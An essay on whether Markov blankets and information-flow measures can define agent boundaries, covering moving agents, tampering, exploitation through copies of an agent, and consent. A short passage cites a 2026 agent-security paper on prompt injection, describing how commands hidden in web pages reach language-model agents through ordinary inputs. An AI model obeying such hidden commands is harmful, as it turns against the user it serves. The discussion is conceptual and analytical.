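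Movement causes a different problem, according to an argument that Demski (2023) credits to Sam Eisenstat in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*. If each variable in a causal model describes what is happening at a particular place and time, the variables at the surface of a stationary agent can form a blanket. But a grasshopper might jump left or right depending on what it sees. A blanket that covers only the left-hand path misses the grasshopper when it jumps right, and one that covers both paths includes places where the grasshopper isn't. Watching which way it jumps doesn't help, because a blanket is a fact about the model before anyone learns the variables' values.

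We could instead use a variable that describes the grasshopper wherever it is. But Demski objected that we would then have identified the agent before looking for its boundary.

John Wentworth replied that Demski's definition of a blanket was too narrow. He said a blanket can be any random variable that makes the inside and outside independent, not only a set of fixed points in the causal model. One example is the temperature and lighting at the surface of the skin, wherever the skin is. Demski accepted that he had made an unnecessary assumption and marked the post "no longer endorsed". He later replaced this label with a note in the title that agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets "unless they're non-causal".

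Wentworth's blanket can follow the grasshopper because it no longer has to correspond to fixed parts of the causal model. But Demski pointed out that it may then lose the causal properties Critch needs to distinguish inputs from outputs. A blanket defined by statistical independence alone doesn't show the direction of flow, as McLean had said of nondeducibility. One commenter suggested a possible solution: building a second causal model of large-scale things such as grasshoppers and making sure that interventions in it correspond to interventions in the detailed one.

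In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) present an algorithm that labels each small element as part of an object's interior, its boundary or the environment. The labels can change over time, so the boundary can move. In simple tests, the algorithm correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, whose flame travels along and consumes new material. They say a Markov blanket shows only that a system *can* be divided in a certain way. In their view, the statistical behaviour of an object's boundary determines what kind of object it is.

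A boundary can follow an object without separating its interior from its surroundings, however. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, simulated two chemicals that form spots. The spots grow, divide, compete and die. He outlined each spot afresh in every frame, so the outline moved with it, and measured how strongly the concentration inside was related to the concentration just outside:

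| What the analyst takes into account | Change in the dependence between inside and outside |
|---|---|
| The flow of chemicals across the boundary | up 73% |
| The concentrations at the boundary | down 19% |

Conditioning on the flow made the separation worse because the flow depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides. It is a collider, like membership of the club for the rich or famous, so knowing it creates a dependence between the two concentrations. A band of the surrounding chemicals about as thick as a spot's radius did separate the inside from what lay beyond, but Pearson notes that this would happen in any field with only short-range effects. He tested Friston's same-moment condition, so his results don't count directly against Critch's measures, but they do show that an analyst who picks the wrong boundary variable can mistake a dependence created by conditioning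 for a leak.

### Tampering and responsibility

Suppose an intruder always resets a bit in an agent's memory to 0, bypassing the agent's senses. This looks like a clear violation, but infiltration is 0 because the intruder always does the same thing, so the state of the environment doesn't help predict the bit. If the intruder is present only half the time, at random, and the bit would otherwise be 0 or 1 equally often, infiltration rises to half a bit. Occasional tampering therefore scores worse than constant tampering.

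Considering an intervention gives a more sensible result. If someone removed the intruder, the bit would keep its value, so the intruder is affecting the agent however predictable she is. Knowledge gain is irrelevant here because the tampering can do harm without the intruder or the agent learning anything.

Causal flow is also better for working out who is responsible. A person who scans a patient and a person who infers the same illness from a relative's test may learn exactly the same thing, but only the first has acted on the patient's body or received anything from it. To hold someone responsible for a crossing, we also need to know whether it would have happened without them. Lakin mentions that our brain waves constantly spread into the fields around us. The interior is therefore always affecting the outside, though usually nobody has made it do so.

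Causal flow can't account for all the ways one agent can take control of another, because some of them use the proper channels. A lie, for example, reaches its victim through the ears, so it causes no infiltration. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, describes a similar weakness in programs that read web pages and documents while carrying out a user's instructions. The language model processes the trusted instructions and the untrusted text as one sequence, so an attacker can hide commands in a web page. The commands enter through the passive boundary, like any other input. For this reason, one commenter on Lakin's post objected that it doesn't help very much to guarantee that attacks can only come through the known channels.

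The same commenter described an attack that doesn't require anything to cross the boundary. An agent trying to understand a dangerous program might model it so well that the model takes over. Like the twin's test result, the model can match something that never directly affected it, since the agent could have built the model from clues and guesses. A rule that only restricted causal flow into the agent would not prevent this.

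### Exposure and exploitation

Knowledge gain is usually the better guide for judging how vulnerable an agent is. The buyer who has a copy of the seller's bargaining program can try offers on the copy until she finds the lowest price it will accept, and then offer the seller that price. She would have the same advantage if she had learned the price through a leak in the seller's computer. But since she learned it from the copy, sealing the computer wouldn't remove her advantage. The seller would have to change the program or make some of its choices random.

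In discussing exfiltration, Lakin says that people who don't want others to predict them take evasive action. But someone can predict an agent without exfiltration, by using a copy, a twin or the agent's past actions. Either exfiltration is too narrow to capture what Lakin has in mind, or prediction is a separate threat. The second seems better, because an agent needs different defences against each.

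Knowledge gain also distinguishes harmless crossings from dangerous ones. If M leaks out masked with noise that nobody can recover, nobody can use the leak against the agent. Someone choosing which of an agent's many small leaks to fix should start with those an adversary could learn from, including leaks that become informative when combined. Knowing only that the interior affects the outside would be little help in choosing, since this is true of almost every physical system.

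The choice also affects whether agents could adopt respect for boundaries as a common rule. Critch speculates that such rules tend to emerge among living systems because agents can describe boundaries in terms that don't depend on anyone's preferences, such as mutual information and causation. But mutual information depends on a distribution, and two agents with different beliefs may disagree about how much one of them has learned. Whether one agent's interior affects another doesn't depend on what either believes, although both may be unable to establish it by watching. An agent is also more likely to know what it is doing to another agent than what it might infer about that agent. Both points favour a causal rule for what agents may do to each other, even if each agent needs to consider knowledge gain when protecting itself.

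### When an agent opens its own boundary

Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that exchange DNA. Alex opens its boundary in a way that leaves Bailey free to decide whether to open its own. If Bailey opens, DNA crosses both boundaries, but Critch says this does not violate Bailey's boundary, because the exchange followed Bailey's *decision rule*.

A decision rule, in his sense, takes the system's interior, actions and perceptions and gives the probabilities of its next interior state and actions:

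r(V, A, P) → probabilities of V′ and A′.

Since the decision rule leaves out the environment, it can describe the system perfectly only if there is no infiltration. While Alex's DNA is entering Bailey, Bailey's next interior state depends directly on something in the environment, so no decision rule can fully describe the exchange. Critch's condition makes more sense if it applies just before the exchange, when Bailey decides whether to open, and afterwards, when Bailey should still be able to make decisions.

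Now suppose Alex pierces Bailey's membrane and forces the same exchange. The same DNA crosses in each direction, and an observer who examined the two organisms afterwards could learn the same things. So neither causal flow from the interior nor knowledge gain distinguishes the forced exchange from the voluntary one.

Only the voluntary exchange depends on Bailey's decision. If someone had intervened to keep Bailey closed, it would not have happened, but the forced exchange still would have. Consent therefore requires a separate causal connection, from the agent's decision to the crossing. Menges's account of privacy as source control requires something similar.

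This condition isn't enough for consent either. Suppose Alex releases a chemical that makes any organism of Bailey's kind open up. Bailey's decision rule keeps operating, and Bailey would have stayed closed if it had decided differently, but Alex has in effect made the decision. The chemical might even reach Bailey through its ordinary senses, in which case it would cause no infiltration. With people, we would also ask what they knew when they agreed and whether they could have refused without being punished. Critch cites the Belmont Report, which sets out ethical principles for research on human subjects, as a model of how a powerful institution should respect people's ability to make decisions. Applying such principles requires judging how someone reached a decision, as well as checking that the decision had an effect.

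Security policies can explicitly permit some information flows, such as declassification, and this permission is partly equivalent to consent. But someone other than the secret's owner may write the policy, so a flow can comply with it without the owner's consent.

The amount of information that crosses the boundary also doesn't show whether the crossing is good for the agent. LuValle and colleagues construct simple controllers with identical information-flow scores but opposite results at their task. A medicine and a poison could likewise affect a cell's interior to the same extent. Giving a patient the medicine by force still violates the patient's boundary. A definition of boundaries can't settle whether it is ethical to give the poison at the patient's request.

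Consent also requires an agent that can already make decisions. Another reader of Critch's post asked how his theory would treat a baby, whose boundaries develop gradually before and after birth, or a dying person who loses the ability to act over several years. The measures can be applied to a fetus as easily as to an adult, but a fetus can't decide whether to let a surgeon operate on it. Someone else has to decide for it, and under Critch's test it would have no decision rule of its own for others to respect.
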